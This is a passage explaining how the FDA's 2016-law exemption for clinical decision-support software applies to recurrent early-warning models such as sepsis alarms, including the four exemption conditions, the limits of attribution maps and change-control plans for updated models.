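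In the United States, whether clinicians can review the reasons for a recommendation affects which rules apply. A law of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in guidance that it last revised in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as monitors.
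2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A recurrent early-warning model will usually fail at least one of these conditions. If it reads a continuous stream from a bedside monitor, it analyses a pattern and so does not meet the first condition. An urgent alarm also leaves little time for the independent review that the fourth condition requires. The FDA has given software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device.

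Hospitals can still use a model that fails the conditions, but its manufacturer generally has to satisfy the FDA that the software is safe and effective for its stated purpose, which it can do with evidence of performance. An attribution map would not be enough to avoid this requirement, since a clinician who sees which measurements raised the score still may not be able to judge whether the score is right.

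The FDA also lets manufacturers of models that change after approval submit a plan that specifies future updates and the tests each one must pass. This partly answers the objection of Véliz and colleagues that algorithms, unlike aspirin, change. The plan does not cover changes in the patients, which a hospital can detect only by continuing to compare the model's predictions with what happens to them.
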